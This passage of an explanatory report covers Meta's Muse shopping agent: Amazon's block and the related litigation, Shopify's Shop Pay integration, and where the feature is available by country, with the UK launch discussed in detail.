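The complaint about identification is the easiest to assess. Amazon requires agents to include a short identifying text in their requests to its website (Deutscher, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*). Meta could presumably add this text with little effort, but that would make Muse much easier to block.

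Meta didn't respond to requests for comment from Bloomberg, Business Insider or GeekWire. The closest it has come to a reply is an earlier statement that Muse can't see people's passwords. That doesn't contradict Amazon, because Meta still stores them. Amazon also says Muse looks at past orders when the user asks it to. Many customers would find that useful, though Amazon can reasonably object to an outside company accessing accounts on its site without identifying itself.

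The law gives Amazon only partial support. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent, and won a preliminary injunction against the agent. A federal appeals court vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, explain that the court considered Amazon unlikely to succeed under federal and California laws against unauthorized computer access. But the decision didn't stop Amazon from blocking agents that break its terms. Amazon has since amended its complaint, and Constantin notes that both the amended complaint and its block on Muse rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

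Any merchant with its own website could also try to keep agents out. A small brand would find it harder to detect an agent that doesn't identify itself, and it has less to gain from blocking one.

#### Talks since September

People familiar with the talks told Herrera that by late November, Amazon and Meta had met several times to discuss connecting Muse to Amazon's store but had not reached a deal. The main issues were search results and advertising, and any agreement would probably need approval from both chief executives.

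These issues suggest that Amazon's motives go beyond security. Amazon earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, nearly 10% of its revenue, and much of that depends on people looking at its pages. An agent that goes straight to the best pair of shoes may skip the sponsored pairs above it. Amazon's executives also worry that agents will weaken its relationship with customers. Jassy said in November that Amazon might allow outside agents if they offered a "fair exchange of value," which sounds more like negotiating over money than objecting in principle.

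The security complaints may still be sincere, and a formal connection could address them, since Muse would then identify itself and wouldn't need the customer's password. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

#### Why Shopify decided differently

Albu presents the two decisions as part of a wider divide between platforms that let outside agents into their checkouts and those that try to keep them out. Much of the difference comes from how the companies make money. Shopify gains from its merchants' sales whether a person or an agent places the order, and it has no single storefront full of ads that Muse would bypass. If Muse bought from Amazon, Amazon would get the sale but might lose the advertising revenue that normally comes with it.

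Individual merchants benefit from additional sales, as Shopify does, but they share Amazon's concern about losing direct contact with customers. Unlike Amazon, a small brand can't negotiate its own terms with Meta, so in practice it chooses among the settings Shopify offers.

Amazon's block could help some merchants. If the running brand sells the same shoes on Amazon and on its own Shopify store, Muse can currently buy them only from the Shopify store. The brand would gain a direct sale that might otherwise have gone through Amazon. This advantage would shrink if Amazon and Meta reached a deal.

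## When and where the feature is available

By late November 2026, Muse users could probably pay with Shop Pay at stores that support it. The latest evidence is coverage of Muse's UK launch on November 24. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Muse can check out with Link or, "at supported stores," with Shop Pay. GeekRadar described checkout similarly that day.

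Neither Meta nor Shopify appears to have announced when the feature went live. Coverage suggests it became generally available between September 22 and November 24. It is also unclear which countries have it.

### Four kinds of availability

Some of the confusion comes from the word "available," which can refer to four different things.

| What is available | Who decides | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
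| Muse in a country | Meta | At least six countries by November 24 |
| Shop Pay on a store's website | The merchant, if Shopify offers it Shop Pay | Varies by store |
| Shop Pay inside Muse | Meta and Shopify | Reported on November 24 for supported stores |
| Shopify direct checkout on Meta | Shopify, Meta and the merchant | US customers only, as of September 9 |

On September 8, Muse was available only in the US. Someone in Toronto couldn't ask Muse to buy the running shoes, but could buy them with Shop Pay on the brand's website if the brand shipped to Canada. Someone in Chicago could ask Muse to find the same shoes, but might have had to pay with Link instead of Shop Pay.

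### The conflicting statements of September 8

Meta's launch announcement listed Shop Pay as "coming soon," along with support for the password manager 1Password. According to Vaizle, Shopify's post from the same day described Shop Pay purchases in the Muse app as already possible.

RetailBoss' *Shopify Connects Its Product Catalog With Meta's Muse AI Agent* summarized Shopify's post much as Vaizle did, so Vaizle probably didn't misread it. According to the summary, Muse searches Shopify Catalog and "supports purchases in the app with Shop Pay." But that wording describes how a purchase works, and companies often describe a new feature in the present tense before everyone has it.

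Both statements could be roughly true if Meta released Shop Pay in stages, starting with a small group of users. The Shopify checkout mode that Kaziukėnas found in Muse's code on launch day fits a staged release, but it doesn't show that anyone could use Shop Pay yet. A report of a Shop Pay purchase would be better evidence, but neither Vaizle nor PPC Land mentioned one, although Vaizle wrote only a day after the launch.

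The companies may also have meant different things. By September 9, Shopify's documentation described direct checkout on Meta as available to US customers, and Shopify's merchant terms cover selling through Meta. Shopify might therefore have been describing its checkout for Meta's services, while Meta was describing a second wallet that users could choose instead of Link. But in both summaries, Shopify's post was specifically about Muse, which weakens this explanation.

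Alternatively, the release may have been delayed. If Shopify prepared its post for a joint launch and Meta then held Shop Pay back, the post would have been wrong when it was published. Lütke's announcement two weeks later fits either a delay or a staged release that was about to expand to more stores.

The evidence isn't strong enough to choose between these explanations. Meta's statement is safer to rely on, because Meta controls which payment methods Muse offers. Most people who bought something with Muse in its first days probably couldn't use Shop Pay.

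### From "coming soon" to supported stores

Lütke's announcement on September 21 didn't make clear when the feature would start. The next day, Hutchinson wrote that Muse "will be able to" make purchases on all Shopify stores, and Albu noted that the companies had given no timeline for the feature to reach all Muse users. Albu's wording doesn't rule out that some users already had Shop Pay, but it isn't evidence that they did.

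On October 1, Kitson still reported that Shopify purchases were coming "soon." The article credits another publication, Emerce, and its information may have been a week or more old. If the information was current, Shop Pay became generally available between October 1 and November 24. Otherwise, it could have become available in the last days of September.

In its September announcement, Meta said that Muse could pay with Link and that Shop Pay was coming soon. According to Faisal's November account of the UK launch, Muse can pay with Link or Shop Pay, and Meta says PayPal is coming soon. This suggests that Shop Pay had become available in Muse by November.

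Faisal and GeekRadar were both covering the same announcement from Meta, so their reports aren't two independent confirmations. Neither described placing an order with Shop Pay. Their reports are good evidence that Meta now presents the feature as available, but weaker evidence that it works reliably or at every store that accepts Shop Pay.

A user can check whether the feature is available by asking Muse to prepare an order from a store that accepts Shop Pay. If the approval request names the payment method, the user can see whether Shop Pay is an option and then press Deny. One failed attempt wouldn't prove the feature is unavailable, because stores don't accept Shop Pay for every order.

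### Countries and devices

Meta first launched Muse only in the US. Canada's App Store didn't list Muse on launch day, according to iPhone in Canada (2026). Ingham (2026) reported in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* that Muse had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada by November 9.

Muse later launched in more countries. Hutchinson (2026) wrote in *Meta expands Muse to the U.K.* that it had reached Australia the week before the UK and was also available in the US, Canada, Japan and Singapore. Faisal also lists Mexico among the earlier launches. Hutchinson may have left it out, or Faisal may have included it by mistake, so people in Mexico can check their app store.

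The table shows what the coverage establishes about each place. "App" means the iPhone and Android apps.

| Date | Country | App | Web | WhatsApp | Shop Pay in Muse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 8 | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| By November 9 | Canada | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| November 16–22 | Australia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| By November 24 | Japan and Singapore | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
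| By November 24 | Mexico, according to Faisal only | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| November 24 | UK | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reported for supported stores |
| November 24 | US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probable |

Many of the unknown entries for the app, web and WhatsApp are probably "yes." Meta launched Muse on the same devices and services in the US and the UK, and there is no obvious reason it would have done otherwise in Canada or Australia. The entries for Shop Pay are harder to guess because a payment service may need separate arrangements in each country.

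The last row is also an inference. The November reports were about the UK, but Shop Pay probably worked in the US too, because Muse had been running there for eleven weeks and Shopify first offered direct checkout on Meta there.

#### Whether Shop Pay works in WhatsApp

Users can chat with Muse in WhatsApp, but they may not be able to complete every kind of purchase there. Shopify's September post reportedly referred to purchases in the Muse app. The November coverage listed WhatsApp as a place to use Muse and Shop Pay as a way to pay, but didn't specify whether Shop Pay works in WhatsApp.

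Users could probably pay with Shop Pay when they message Muse in WhatsApp. Muse does its work on a computer in Meta's cloud, so where the user types the request shouldn't affect how the store takes the payment. But the user needs to see the approval request and may have to sign in to Shop. If WhatsApp couldn't display one of these steps, Muse could send the user a link to the app or a web page. Someone who asked for the shoes in WhatsApp might have to leave the conversation briefly to approve the $103.20 payment.

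Meta's AI glasses aren't yet an option. In November, Meta still expected to add support for them in the coming months.

### The UK launch

Muse is open to people aged 18 and over in the UK. Levytam (2026) reported in *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* that Muse also supports local retailers and travel services. Meta's UK retail partners include Marks & Spencer, Currys, Argos, Sainsbury's, ASOS and JD Sports.

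A retailer that partners with Meta may not accept Shop Pay. With some partners, users can connect their account so that Muse can repeat a usual order or find a booking. With others, Muse navigates the retailer's website. Meta's announcement, as Hutchinson quotes it, describes both groups but doesn't link either to a payment method. A UK user could therefore ask Muse to look for running shoes at JD Sports and still need another way to pay. A small British brand that isn't on Meta's list might accept Shop Pay because its store runs on Shopify.

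UK users may not be able to use every payment method mentioned in the launch coverage. In September, Stripe offered Link in Muse only to US consumers. GeekRadar's November article describes Link without that restriction, but refers readers to Stripe's September announcement. Stripe may have extended Link to the UK since then, or GeekRadar may have been describing Muse's payment methods in general. Shop Pay's availability in the UK is also uncertain, but less so, because Faisal listed it among the ways to pay in an article about what British users were getting.

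The UK's Competition and Markets Authority worked with Meta on Muse's terms before the launch and is now monitoring how people use the service, according to Hutchinson. The regulator might therefore notice fairly early if many UK users had trouble with payments or refunds.

According to Faisal, Reuters reported days before the UK launch that Muse had mixed up users' bank details when Meta's employees tested it. Faisal does not connect the problem to Shop Pay, which keeps the full card number with Shopify. Still, the report is a reason to check the item, delivery address and payment method on the first few orders.

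### Whether direct checkout is still limited to US customers

The most recent evidence is a September 9 article by Vaizle, which cites Shopify's documentation and said direct checkout on Meta was "currently" available only to US customers. Shopify may have changed the rule since, but none of the coverage of the UK launch reports a change.

UK users could get Shop Pay without getting direct checkout. GeekRadar wrote that shoppers can use their stored details "on sites that support Shop Pay," which could mean that Muse opens a store's website and uses the checkout there.

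Suppose someone in Leeds asks Muse for the running shoes, and the American brand ships to the UK. Under the September rule, the purchase couldn't go through direct checkout. Muse could perhaps place the order on the brand's website and pay with Shop Pay, but the user might have to enter a sign-in code. If Muse couldn't do that, it could give the user a link to the product. So the UK user might have to do more than a US user buying the same pair, even though both have Muse and Shop Pay.

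Direct checkout is limited to US customers, but merchants based elsewhere can qualify if they sell to the US. A shoe brand in Manchester could use it to sell to a Muse user in Boston, but not to one in Manchester. Vaizle's summary doesn't explain how Shopify identifies a US customer. It could use the delivery address, the billing address or the location of the person's Meta account. This would affect an American living in London, or someone in London sending a gift to New York.

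Taxes, consumer law, payment rules or the companies' agreement are more likely reasons for the US-only start than the Universal Commerce Protocol. PPC Land reports that Google has extended its own use of the protocol to Canada, Australia and the UK, three of the countries where Muse is now available. Shopify and Meta could probably offer the feature outside the US without building a new checkout, but they may have to deal with the tax, legal, payment and contractual issues separately for each country.

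Until Shopify announces a change, merchants outside the US should treat direct checkout as a way to reach American customers, though they can still expect some local orders from Muse through their websites.
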